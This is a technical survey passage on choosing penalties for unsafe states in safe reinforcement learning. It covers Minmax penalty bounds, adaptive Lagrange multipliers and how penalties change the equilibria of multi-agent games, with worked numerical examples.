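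### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* allows for random dynamics and the possibility that some risk remains. It calls a policy safe if its probability of reaching an unsafe state is as low as possible. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe for any task rewards within a given range. It replaces the reward for the step that reaches an unsafe state, rather than being subtracted from it.

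Two properties of the environment determine how large the penalty has to be. The diameter $D$ is the longest time that a policy takes, on average, to reach any final state, safe or unsafe, from the worst starting point. The controllability, written here as $\kappa$, is the smallest non-zero difference in the probability of avoiding unsafe states between two policies that do not randomize. The 2023 version of the paper gives the threshold as

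$$P>\frac{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D}{\kappa}$$

The reasoning is short. If a policy is riskier than necessary, it is riskier by at least $\kappa$, and so it loses at least $\kappa P$ more through the penalty. The most it can gain in return is the full range of rewards at every step of the longest run, or $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$. (This holds if the range includes zero and there is no discounting.)

The paper's motivating example is a chain walk, in which an agent moves along a row of states. When the penalty was too small, the best policy could be unsafe, and when it was too large, learning could take longer. A chain with three states shows how the formula works. The left end is unsafe, the right end is the goal, and the agent starts in the middle. The agent can either stride or creep. Striding moves it right 80% of the time and left 20% of the time. Creeping leaves it in place 80% of the time,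 moves it right 19% of the time and moves it left 1% of the time.

An agent that always creeps needs 5 steps on average and ends up on the left in 5% of runs. One that strides needs a single step and ends up there in 20% of runs. The diameter is therefore 5, the controllability is 0.15 and, for rewards between −1 and 0, the formula gives $5/0.15=33.3$. How much penalty the agent needs in order to prefer creeping depends on the task:

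| Reward (0 unless stated) | Return from striding | Return from creeping | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 whenever the agent stays in place | $-0.2P$ | $-4-0.05P$ | 26.7 |
| −1 for every creeping step | $-0.2P$ | $-4.95-0.05P$ | 33.0 |
| −1 for every striding step | $-0.8-0.2P$ | $-0.05P$ | 0 |

No task with rewards in this range requires a larger penalty than the task in the second row, so the chain's Minmax penalty is 33.0. The formula gives a slightly higher value, within 1% of this, because it counts five full steps of reward, although the penalty replaces the last step's reward in 5% of the runs.

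The 2023 version also claimed that with any penalty below the threshold, the best policy is unsafe for all task rewards. The last row of the table is a counterexample, since the agent creeps even without a penalty. Another is a delivery robot whose customer is on the near side of the warehouse. Its quickest route never comes near the forklifts, and it takes that route at any $P$. The claim would still not be quite true with "some task rewards" in place of "all task rewards", because on the chain a penalty of 33.1 is below the formula's value but is large enough for every task in the range.

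A 2024 presentation of *ROSARL* drops the claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works regardless of the task, which implies only that a smaller penalty fails for at least one task. It also replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound, and adds a theorem that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) has the agent set the penalty itself, from the gap between the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far.

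The controllability also makes the formula very sensitive to differences that a designer may not care about. Suppose the agent on the chain had one more way of moving, as fast as creeping but with a 5.1% risk. The smallest difference between two policies would drop from 0.15 to 0.001, and the formula would require a penalty of 5,000 to rule out an extra risk of one in a thousand.

### What a designer can know in advance

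The assumptions behind the three results differ as follows:

| | Massiani and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues | *ROSARL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | No randomness | No randomness in the main result | Random |
| After an unsafe state | Run ends | Agent stays there and receives $-C$ at every step | Run ends |
| Needed besides the rewards and discount factor | Time to failure, lowest safe value | Time to failure | Diameter, controllability |
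| Best policy | Never fails | Never fails | Fails as rarely as possible |

Each formula includes a number that normally comes from a complete model of the environment, but none requires the model itself. Designers choose the discount factor and the reward. The lowest safe value is harder to find, although $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ is always a valid, if pessimistic, substitute. Designers can sometimes work out the time to failure from physics. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car, which has to look ahead only as far as the time it needs to stop. They did not know the true value for their simulated walking robots, so they tried 5 and 10 steps and kept 10, which worked slightly better.

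Massiani and colleagues say the viability kernel is rarely known accurately, and they regard their formula mainly as a guide to what makes a penalty too small. Diameter and controllability are even harder to determine because they are extremes over all policies. Anyone who could compute them would already know how risky every policy is and would hardly need a penalty to find the safest one.

Any penalty above the threshold works in theory, but a very large one can slow learning in practice. When Thomas and colleagues increased $C$, their agent violated the safety condition less often but took longer to earn high rewards. Massiani and colleagues warn that overly large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

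The paper also points out that its proof does not cover neural networks, because the proof requires the values inside the kernel to be independent of those outside. A network that estimates both with the same weights breaks this independence, so a huge penalty for crashing may also lower its estimates for safe states nearby. Whether a finite penalty is always enough for a trained network was an open question when the paper was written.

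Another gap between theory and practice comes from algorithms that reward an agent for acting randomly. The widely used soft actor-critic algorithm adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature $\alpha$. The best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, which is never zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes this policy completely safe.

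Suppose an agent at the edge of the kernel has two actions, and the fatal one has a $Q$ value 7 lower than the other. At a temperature of 1, it picks the fatal action about once in 1,100 choices. Over 1,000 such choices, it has a 60% chance of picking the fatal action at least once.

A larger penalty can make this probability as small as the designer likes. Massiani and colleagues also prove that above some finite penalty, the most likely action in each state is the same as it would be if fatal actions were forbidden. A designer can therefore train with randomness and then have the agent always take its most likely action. In their experiments, agents trained at a higher temperature stayed further from a cliff edge, because fewer actions are safe near the edge, but they took longer to reach the goal.

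Thomas and colleagues built their algorithm on soft actor-critic. Their bound is for a policy that always takes the highest-value action, so it does not strictly apply to the randomized policy their algorithm trains.

### When some risk is unavoidable

Suppose the delivery robot still strays among the forklifts on one trip in ten on the short route, but now also does so on one trip in a hundred on the long route, at the same two steps. The short route's return is $95.1-0.195P$ and the long route's is $86.0-0.0195P$. The robot switches to the long route at $P=51.8$, which is little changed from before. But the long route's return now also falls as $P$ grows, and it becomes negative when $P$ exceeds about 4,410. Above that penalty, the robot will stop delivering parcels if it can stay at the depot for a return of 0.

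Never leaving the depot is the only policy without any risk, so the penalty has enforced the safety requirement correctly, but the designer probably wanted something else. If staying at the depot also carried some risk, no policy would be safe, and the viability kernel, adapted to random dynamics, would be empty. Massiani and colleagues consider their definition of safety unsuitable for such systems and suggest limiting the risk instead, though a constant penalty is generally a poor way to enforce a non-zero limit.

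An infinite penalty fails more abruptly. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trains language models to reason within a limit on worst-case cost. It proves that if the best policy's value stays finite as the penalty grows without bound, that policy has zero probability of incurring the penalty. If no policy can keep within the cost limit, every policy's value becomes minus infinity and the guarantee no longer holds. The paper suggests checking before training that the cost limit is high enough for some correct answers from a model trained by imitation to meet it.

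Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, worked out how to choose between policies when all of them risk reaching a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. When a dead end has a price, it makes sense to add that price to the other expected costs and minimize the total. For example, someone who risks missing a concert by taking a cheap connecting flight can lose no more than the price of the concert ticket.

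If climbers on Mount Everest assign death an infinite penalty, every route has an infinite expected cost because every route carries some risk of death, so expected cost cannot be used to distinguish a careful route from a reckless one. Kolobov and colleagues propose first minimizing the probability of a dead end, then choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that achieve that minimum. They show that a large enough finite penalty leads to the same choice.

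The finite version needed one correction because it could rate a state as worse than a dead end even when the goal was still reachable. For example, suppose a state's only action costs $\epsilon(P+1)$ and leads to a dead end with probability $1-\epsilon$ and to the goal with probability $\epsilon$. The state's expected cost is $(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon(P+1)=P+\epsilon$, which is more than the dead end's $P$. Raising $P$ does not help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and take the penalty $P$ whenever its expected cost would otherwise be at least $P$.

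This rule penalizes giving up as much as ending in a dead end. It would remove the delivery robot's incentive to stay at the depot, because not delivering the parcel would itself count as a failure. A penalty on the forklift zone alone does not penalize the robot for failing to deliver, so the robot stays at the depot when the penalty is above 4,410.

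## Finding a workable penalty during training

A penalty far above the theoretical threshold tends to work badly in practice, because an agent learns from a limited number of samples and a huge penalty distorts what it learns from them.

### The costs of an oversized penalty

Suppose an agent estimates the value of a state next to lava by moving its estimate 10% of the way towards the result of each run through that state. The state is harmless for a trained agent, but early in training a random move takes the agent into the lava. If the estimate was 0.5 and the penalty is 1, the estimate drops to 0.35. If the penalty is 100, it drops to −9.55, and the agent needs 29 visits that avoid the lava and return 0.5 each to bring it above zero. An agent that avoids states with low estimates may never make those visits, even if the best route passes through that state.

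A large penalty also makes the return noisier. If one run in 100 includes a single unsafe visit, the penalty contributes a standard deviation of about $P/10$. Estimating the average return to within about 1 unit then takes roughly one run at $P=10$ and 10,000 runs at $P=1{,}000$. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained training method, warns that large penalties can make agents overly cautious and can amplify the variance of the gradient, the estimated direction in which to change the policy.

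*ROSARL* tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small gridworld with one lava square. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its chosen action with a probability of 0.25. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 70 runs. With small penalties, the agent settled on policies that often ended early in the lava, while larger penalties made it safer but slower to settle on a policy. The paper plots normalized results, which show the direction of this trade-off but not its size.

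*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) compares three reward designs for a team of agents that must collect data and then move to their final positions. It uses PPO, with 30 training runs for each design. The trained teams needed 105.8 steps on average with a large penalty for not finishing, 27.8 with no penalty, and 18.1 with a penalty that was adjusted during training. The large penalty was clearly worse than none, although it applied to failed runs rather than unsafe states.

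An optimizer that does not have to learn by trial and error can cope with a very large penalty. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, controlled the heating and ventilation of simulated buildings with an optimizer that uses a model of the building to compute the best action at every step. They either forbade temperatures outside a comfort band or penalized them in proportion to the deviation. The score combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, and lower is better:

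| Treatment of the comfort band | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden to leave it | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The largest penalty did no harm here. It gave the same scores as forbidding the violation, as theory predicts.

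### Sweeping by hand

The most basic way to find a penalty is to train with several values and keep the best result. The designer must choose the values, complete a full training run for each, and decide how to weigh reward against the remaining violations. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on robot locomotion, most work that uses fixed weights finds them this way or by automated search. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem, because a weight has no simple relation to how well the final policy meets the requirement.

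A penalty chosen by a sweep also may not work in situations the sweep didn't cover. In the table above, the best weight on the training scenarios was 10,000, but on the unseen buildings it did 3.9% worse than forbidding violations. The smallest sufficient weight depends on the shadow price, which is how much energy and carbon it takes to reduce discomfort by one more unit. The shadow price varies with the building and climate. The chosen weight did 11.6% worse than forbidding violations in Phoenix, but no differently in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. A much larger weight would have been safe everywhere, but it makes training slower and less reliable for an agent that learns by trial and error.

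### Estimating the penalty from the agent's own values

*ROSARL* has the agent set the penalty while it learns. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated, all starting at 0. The recorded rewards also count as values when it updates $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$. When it reaches an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with

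$$\min\left(r_{\min},\; V_{\min}-V_{\max}\right)$$

The designer only has to mark the unsafe states. The difference between the two values replaces the product of the reward range and the diameter in the theoretical threshold. The estimate does not divide by controllability, which is 1 in an environment without randomness. With randomness, according to the paper, accidents should lower the value estimates and thereby gradually raise the penalty. In the gridworld, the learned penalty did grow when random actions became more frequent. The failure rate also rose, because the agent starts next to the lava.

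This correction can leave the penalty too small. One of the tasks on the three-state chain gave a reward of −1 for every creeping step and needed a penalty of 33.0. A Q-learning agent, which values a state by its best action, would never reach that penalty. The lowest reward is −1, so the penalty starts at 1. Striding then has an average value of −0.2, and its estimate never falls below −1, so the penalty stays at 1. The agent keeps striding and reaches the unsafe end in 20% of runs instead of 5%. The correction can also leave the penalty permanently too large after one wildly inaccurate estimate early in training, because the recorded extremes never reset.

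The paper's main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a goal within 1,000 steps, and hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The paper compared the standard algorithm TRPO, two constrained methods (TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO) with a cost limit of 0, and TRPO with the learned penalty, over 10 runs each. The first three earned high returns but often hit hazards. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned lower returns. The paper also ran the constrained methods with the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25, but this was a weak test of them because an episode that ends at the first collision can hardly exceed that limit.

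When hazards did not end the episode, the agent with the learned penalty still had the fewest violations but struggled to earn rewards. This version is closer to Zhang and colleagues' games.

### Starting from the safest policy

Geibel and Wysotzki begin with an infinite penalty and lower it. The designer sets a limit on the probability of reaching an error state. The penalty is $1/\xi$, where $\xi$ is their weight on the return. At $\xi=0$ the agent ignores the reward and learns the safest policy it can find. If even this policy exceeds the limit, the designer knows from the start that the limit is probably too strict. Otherwise they raise $\xi$ in small steps, and the agent continues learning from its existing estimates after each increase. The search ends when the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

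One experiment used a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error states along two edges and two goals, one of them close to the error states. The agent moved in an unintended direction 21% of the time, and the risk limit was 13%. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The policy with the highest average value, 0.46, exceeded the limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$, equivalent to a penalty of about 1.56, where its policy fell between these two and met the limit.

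The designer also chooses the size of the steps and decides when the policy has settled after each one. The search is slow, but it approaches the limit from the safe side. It is a heuristic and covers only policies that do not randomize, so it can miss the best policy within the limit.

### Adjusting the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes the place of the fixed $P$ and changes during training according to the rule

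$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{measured cost}-\text{limit})\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the cost is 1 in each unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the measured cost is the density of the unsafe states. The designer supplies the cost, the limit, the step size, a starting value and often a maximum.

Paternain and colleagues proved that this approach can in principle find the best policy within the limit. The proof uses the fact that the possible occupancy measures form a convex set. It assumes that some policy does strictly better than the limit requires, which is impossible when the limit is zero visits. With finitely many states and actions, however, the problem is a linear program, so the assumption is unnecessary and a finite multiplier exists whenever the limit can be met.

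Training may not settle at the right multiplier. Suppose the delivery robot's density in the forklift zone is limited to 0.1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. On the short route the density is 1.95, so each update adds 0.925. After six updates the multiplier is 5.55, which is above the switching point of 4.66, and the robot takes the long route. Each update then subtracts 0.05, and after 18 of them the robot returns to the short route. From then on it takes the short route at about one update in twenty. The average density over training meets the limit, but if training stops while the robot is taking the short route, the designer is left with the unsafe policy.

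With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls, so this robot would stay on the long route. In a task where accidents never stop completely, the multiplier would keep growing and eventually become too large a penalty.

*RAST-MoE-RL* (2025), a paper on ride-hailing, gives conditions for a multiplier to settle. Some policy must meet the limit, and the violation rate must fall as the multiplier rises. Each update near the right value then multiplies the remaining error by $1+\eta a$, where $a$ is the slope of the violation rate, which is negative. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1. The delivery robot's density has no such slope at the switching point because it jumps from 1.95 to 0.

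*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's remedy for oscillation. Their rule responds to the current violation and how quickly it is changing, as well as to the sum of past violations, which is all the basic rule uses. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of disturbances, such as unknown changes in the agent's costs, and derives both earlier rules as special cases.

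The multiplier can also keep adapting after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and update a multiplier between episodes, according to whether the last episode exceeded its cost budget. A higher multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. The multiplier lowered the average cost in all five test environments, but also lowered the return in four, compared with the same kind of agent without one. The prediction covers only the next step, so the multiplier does not directly discourage actions whose costs come later.

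### Fixed penalties and multipliers compared

Chen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the building task. One group had a fixed penalty, with the weight that discomfort has in the score. Another had a multiplier that started at the same weight. In a third group, a model replaced each action with the nearest one it predicted would keep the temperature within the band. The results are averages of two runs, in thousandths per step, and lower is better:

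| | Discomfort, 1.2 million steps | Discomfort, 3 million steps | Total loss, 1.2 million steps | Total loss, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 10.1 | 21.2 | 48.7 | 47.1 |
| Multiplier | 0.6 | 1.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 |
| Corrected actions | 0.12 | 0.13 | 40.0 | 57.2 |

The fixed weight was 3.9 times the shadow price, which in theory was large enough, but the agents did not learn to stay within the band. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak, because all zones of a building share one reward and each zone's violation is only a small part of it. The multiplier amplified that signal, reaching 61 in one run and 50 in the other. Chen and colleagues did not train an agent with a fixed weight of that size, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from adapting the penalty and how much from making it larger.

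*OSIL* (2026), which learns safe behaviour from recorded examples, varied the penalty size more systematically. On one robot task, it tried five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1, both as fixed penalties and as the base of an adaptive one, with five runs each. The adaptive penalty consistently led to lower costs than the fixed ones, but its results still depended on the coefficient, so it still needed tuning. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found fewer and smaller violations with learned multipliers than with either small or large fixed ones.

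### Scaling the reward by the expected cost

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a weight instead of subtracting a penalty. A second value function predicts future costs, and adding the costs so far gives the expected total $C$ for the episode. For a cost limit $d$ and a base $b$ greater than 1, the weight is

$$f(C)=\frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\left(1-b^{\,C-d}\right)$$

With their settings of $b=3$ and $d=25$, the weight falls from 1 at an expected cost of 0 to 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −26 at 28. The agent therefore receives almost its full reward until its expected cost is close to the limit.

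Besides the cost and the limit, the designer supplies the base and a schedule for the limit. Zhang and Guo start with a limit of 50 and lower it to 25 over the first 50 rounds of training, because the cost predictions are poor at first and a strict limit would discourage exploration. Without the schedule, the agent earned much less reward early in training on one task, and less overall on a harder one. They tested bases of 2, 3 and 4, and larger bases kept costs closer to the limit but gave slightly lower rewards.

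On six Safety Gym tasks, with three runs each, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned higher rewards than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary PPO and CPO far exceeded the limit.

The formula works as intended only if rewards are positive. At an expected cost of 28, a reward of −0.1 would become +2.6, so the agent would gain from exceeding the limit. The formula is also undefined at $d=0$, because $b^0-1=0$, so it cannot be used to require that the agent never enter an unsafe state.

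### What the penalty limits

An adaptive penalty can meet its limit and still allow behaviour that the designer wanted to rule out. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with separate rewards and a shared safety constraint, $g(s) \le 0$. They show that the usual method, which subtracts $\lambda g(s)$ from every agent's reward, only keeps the discounted average of $g$ at or below zero.

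For example, suppose two robots must stay at least 2 metres apart, so $g$ is 2 minus their distance. If they spend 90% of the time 3 metres apart and 10% of the time in collision, the average of $g$ is $0.9\times(-1)+0.1\times2=-0.7$. The constraint is met, because the time at a safe distance makes up for the collisions.

Tabas and colleagues propose two replacements for $g$ in the penalty:

- **A limit on probability:** $\mathbf{1}[g(s)\ge\alpha]-\delta$, where the first term is 1 if $g$ is at least $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. This keeps the share of discounted time with such violations at or below $\delta$.
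- **A limit on the worst cases:** $\max(g(s)-\alpha,\,0)-\delta$. The average of $g$ over the worst $1-\beta$ of discounted time is then at most $\alpha+\delta/(1-\beta)$. For the two robots, with $\alpha=0.5$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$, the bound is 0.6, so in the worst tenth of the time they are still at least 1.4 metres apart on average.

The constant penalty of Zhang and colleagues is of the first kind, since it is $P$ in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Safe time therefore cannot offset unsafe time, as it can with $g$. Leaving out $\delta$ makes no difference at a fixed $P$, because $\delta$ would only add the same amount to the reward at every step. But a constant penalty is the same for a near miss and a crash if both count as unsafe.

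Tabas and colleagues tested the replacements with two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region. Over five training runs, the probability version reached a safe joint policy sooner than the usual penalty did. In the worst-case test, the usual penalty made the agents too cautious, and they gave up reward for more safety than the limit required. The designer has to choose $\alpha$ and $\delta$, as well as $\beta$ for the second version. Tabas and colleagues set $\alpha$ for the worst-case test by training once with $\alpha=0$ and measuring how large the violations were.

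They also dealt with a side effect of adaptive penalties. Changing the multiplier also changes the reward, which leaves the agents' value estimates out of date. Their agents therefore learn separate value functions for the original reward and the constraint, and combine them using the current multiplier. This led to safer policies throughout training with either type of penalty.

### Why some violations remain

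*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (Zhong, Zhu et al., 2026) used a penalty to train an emotional-support chatbot. A Q-network chooses one of ten counselling strategies for each message. If a message shows a high risk of suicide or self-harm, the network receives a reward of 4 for choosing crisis intervention and −1 for anything else. A false alarm incurs a penalty of 2. Removing the safety reward raised the share of high-risk messages that the finished chatbot failed to recognize from 31% to 64%.

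The researchers prove that a policy that randomizes the way soft actor-critic's does would almost always choose crisis intervention if the penalty were large enough. They present this as motivation, not a guarantee, because the actual penalty was finite and the network explored differently during training. The network chose a random strategy 90% of the time at first, and this share fell to 10%.

The network chose crisis intervention for 80.7% of 938 high-risk messages, but gave that strategy the highest value for 90.8%. Its estimates were wrong for the other 9.2%, although its input included the annotators' risk label. Random exploration could explain most of the gap between 80.7% and 90.8%. If the test kept the final exploration rate of 10%, the expected share of crisis interventions would be $0.9\times90.8\%+0.1\times10\%=82.7\%$.

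A larger penalty might correct some of the wrong estimates, but it cannot affect choices made at random. With ten strategies and an exploration rate of 10%, the network will still fail to choose crisis intervention in at least 9% of high-risk cases.

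## How a penalty changes the equilibria of a game

For a single agent that can avoid unsafe states, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe. This guarantee does not hold with several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, but the penalty needed to make it act safely depends on what the others do. An agent may have no safe option if the others are reckless. When the others are usually careful, a dangerous action seldom causes harm, so the agent may still find the risk worth taking. The others also respond to the penalty, so the penalty needed can change as the designer raises $P$.

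Whether a joint policy is an equilibrium depends on the rewards, so subtracting the penalty $P$ creates a new game with its own equilibria. Zhang and colleagues object that the best policy found in the new game may not be a correlated equilibrium of the original one, in which case an agent might increase its original reward by ignoring its recommendations. They add that a badly chosen penalty can leave the two games with no equilibrium in common.

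A constant penalty is not potential-based shaping, so it is not guaranteed to leave a game's equilibria unchanged, though in some games it does. For added rewards without this guarantee, Lu and colleagues construct only one game in their proof where the equilibrium changes, so one has to work out the effect of a penalty for each game.

### Game A: both agents are tempted to go fast

Two agents meet once, and each goes fast or slow. The outcome is unsafe if both go fast. In a Markov game the penalty would apply in the unsafe state that follows, but for a single encounter we can subtract it directly from the rewards for that outcome:

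| | Agent 2 slow | Agent 2 fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 fast** | 4, 1 | 2 − $P$, 2 − $P$ |

Without a penalty, each agent does better by going fast whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. "Both fast" is therefore the only equilibrium, even when correlated equilibria are included, and it is unsafe.

The equilibria don't change while $P$ is below 1. When $P$ is above 1, the best reply to a fast agent is to go slow, because that gives a reward of 1, which is more than $2-P$. "Both fast" then stops being an equilibrium, and "one fast, one slow" becomes one, whichever agent is fast. The original and penalized games now have no equilibrium in common, because in the original game the slow agent would gain 1 by going fast.

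There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent goes fast with some probability $q$. Both actions must then have the same expected reward:

$$4(1-q)+(2-P)q=3(1-q)+q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q=\frac{1}{P}$$

Both agents go fast with probability $1/P^2$, which is 1% at $P=10$ and 0.01% at $P=100$. No finite penalty brings this probability to zero. If the other agent goes fast with probability $q$, the threshold penalty for deterring an agent from going fast is $1/q$. In equilibrium, $q$ falls as $P$ rises, so the threshold rises exactly as fast as the penalty.

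Utilitarian selection avoids this mixture. An agent told to go slow would gain 1 by disobeying if the other is also slow, and lose $P-1$ if the other is fast. The coordinating device can therefore recommend "both slow" up to $P-1$ times as often as each version of "one fast, one slow" without giving either agent a reason to disobey. At $P=3$, it recommends "both slow" half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. The total reward is $6-2/(P+1)$, or 5.5 at $P=3$, compared with $6-4/P$ in the mixed equilibrium.

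Choosing among correlated equilibria, rather than only Nash equilibria, matters here. A rule that picked the Nash equilibrium with the highest total would compare the mixture with "one fast, one slow", which has a total of 5. When $P>4$, it would choose the mixture despite the risk.

The selected equilibrium is safe, but whatever the other agent does, an agent told to go slow would still gain 1 in the original game by going fast, so its regret in that game is 1 at every $P$ above 1. Tuning the penalty cannot remove this regret, because the original game has no safe equilibrium. For the same reason, methods that keep the original equilibria cannot select a safe one. An explicit limit of zero unsafe outcomes would leave no equilibrium to choose from, a possibility Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for constrained methods. Their own method selects the equilibrium with the lowest density of unsafe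 states, which in game A is "both fast".

### When the original equilibrium was already safe

Adding a penalty for unsafe states doesn't change a single agent's best policy if that policy is already safe. In a game, a safe equilibrium can also survive the penalty, but the penalty can create a new equilibrium that the agents reach instead.

In a single encounter, an equilibrium whose recommended actions never lead to an unsafe outcome remains an equilibrium under the penalty, because the penalty leaves the rewards for those actions unchanged and can only make deviations less attractive. The original and penalized games can therefore lack a common equilibrium only if every original equilibrium carries some risk, as in game A. In a Markov game, the same reasoning covers the states that the agents reach. However, Zhang and colleagues require the regret to be zero or less in every state, and the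 penalty can raise the regret in states that the agents never reach.

Utilitarian selection can still change the outcome, as the example of the two robots at the crossing shows. The device originally recommended "both slow down" half the time and never "both drive on", for an expected combined reward of 10.5. Suppose the designer subtracts 10 from each robot's reward if both drive on. The old recommendations are still an equilibrium, but a robot told to slow down now risks more by driving on, so the device can recommend "both slow down" more often. Utilitarian selection raises the share of that recommendation to 12/14, or 86%, for an expected combined reward of 11.57.

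Under the policy selected with the penalty, a robot told to slow down would do better in the original game by driving on. Driving on gives it 1 more reward if the other robot slows down, which happens with probability 12/13, and 2 less otherwise. The regret is $12/13-2/13=0.77$. The penalty was not needed for safety and the robots never incur it, but it has moved the selected policy outside the original set of equilibria.

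The changed equilibrium is an advantage if the penalty still applies after training. The robots earn more because the penalty deters them from exploiting each other, and it never has to be imposed. If the penalty applies only during training, the robots keep the extra reward only if they don't exploit each other afterwards, even when they could gain by doing so.

### Game B: no agent can prevent the harm alone

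In the second game, two agents can each brake at a cost of 0.1. The outcome is unsafe unless both brake, and all other rewards are zero:

| | Agent 2 brakes | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 brakes** | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.1 − $P$, −$P$ |
| **Agent 1 does not** | −$P$, −0.1 − $P$ | −$P$, −$P$ |

When $P > 0.1$, "both brake" is an equilibrium, because an agent that stopped braking would gain 0.1 and lose $P$. But "neither brakes" is an equilibrium at every $P$, because an agent that braked alone would lose 0.1 and still receive the penalty. In Massiani and colleagues' single-agent terms, each agent's viability kernel is empty as long as the other does not brake, so their guarantee does not apply.

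Utilitarian selection works well in this game. The total is −0.2 if both agents brake and $-2P$ if neither does, so it selects "both brake" for any $P$ above 0.1. It requires a central procedure that knows both agents' values and can change their actions together.

Even a central procedure can fail to find a stationary equilibrium when there are several states. Garrido-Merchán reports a result by Zinkevich and colleagues about two small games in which two agents take turns. The games have the same $Q$ function but different stationary equilibria, so no rule that derives a policy from $Q$ alone can find the equilibria of both games. In these games, repeatedly updating the values and applying utilitarian selection produces a cycle of policies instead of a single stationary one.

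Independent learners update their policies separately, each from its own rewards. In game B, braking pays if the other agent brakes with a probability above $0.1/P$. What they learn therefore depends on where they start:

- If both begin by choosing at random, each brakes half the time, and a penalty above 0.2 is enough to teach them to brake.
- If they have already learned not to brake but still choose a random action 10% of the time, each brakes 5% of the time. The penalty must then exceed 2.
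- If they have stopped exploring, no penalty is enough.

A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero tends to create the second situation, because the agents first learn that braking is wasteful and this learning must be reversed as the multiplier rises. The problem also grows quickly with the number of agents. If ten agents all have to brake, a penalty of 52 is enough from a random start, but if each brakes only 5% of the time, the penalty must be about 51 billion.

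Continued exploration can make one equilibrium more likely than another. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters get 4 each for hunting a stag together and 3 each for hunting hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. Suppose one hunter at a time reconsiders and usually picks the action with the higher reward. With little randomness, the hunters spend 99.995% of their time on hares, the worse equilibrium, because a partner's mistake lowers a stag hunter's reward by 3 but doesn't affect a hare hunter's. More data or a larger network would not change this result.

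In game B, the same learning rule makes the safe equilibrium more likely than the unsafe one if the penalty is large enough. An agent that switches alone from "both brake" loses $P-0.1$, while one that switches alone from "neither brakes" loses 0.1, so "both brake" is more robust when $P$ is above 0.2. At $P=1$ and with the same amount of randomness, the agents would spend 99.9% of their time there. A larger penalty cannot remove the unsafe equilibrium, but it can make learners less likely to end up in it.

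The mixed equilibrium of game A is less of a problem for independent learners. If one agent goes fast slightly more often than $1/P$, the other does better by going slow, and the first then does better by always going fast. Small differences therefore grow until one agent is fast and the other slow, but the designer cannot easily predict which agent will be the fast one.

### Improving safety one agent at a time

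The trap in game B does not depend on how much reward an agent loses by braking. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) presents a method whose first part ignores reward and searches only for states from which the agents can stay safe forever. With ten agents and five actions each, every state has almost 9.8 million joint actions, which would take too long to search. The method instead improves one agent's action at a time while the others keep theirs, so it has to compare only 50.

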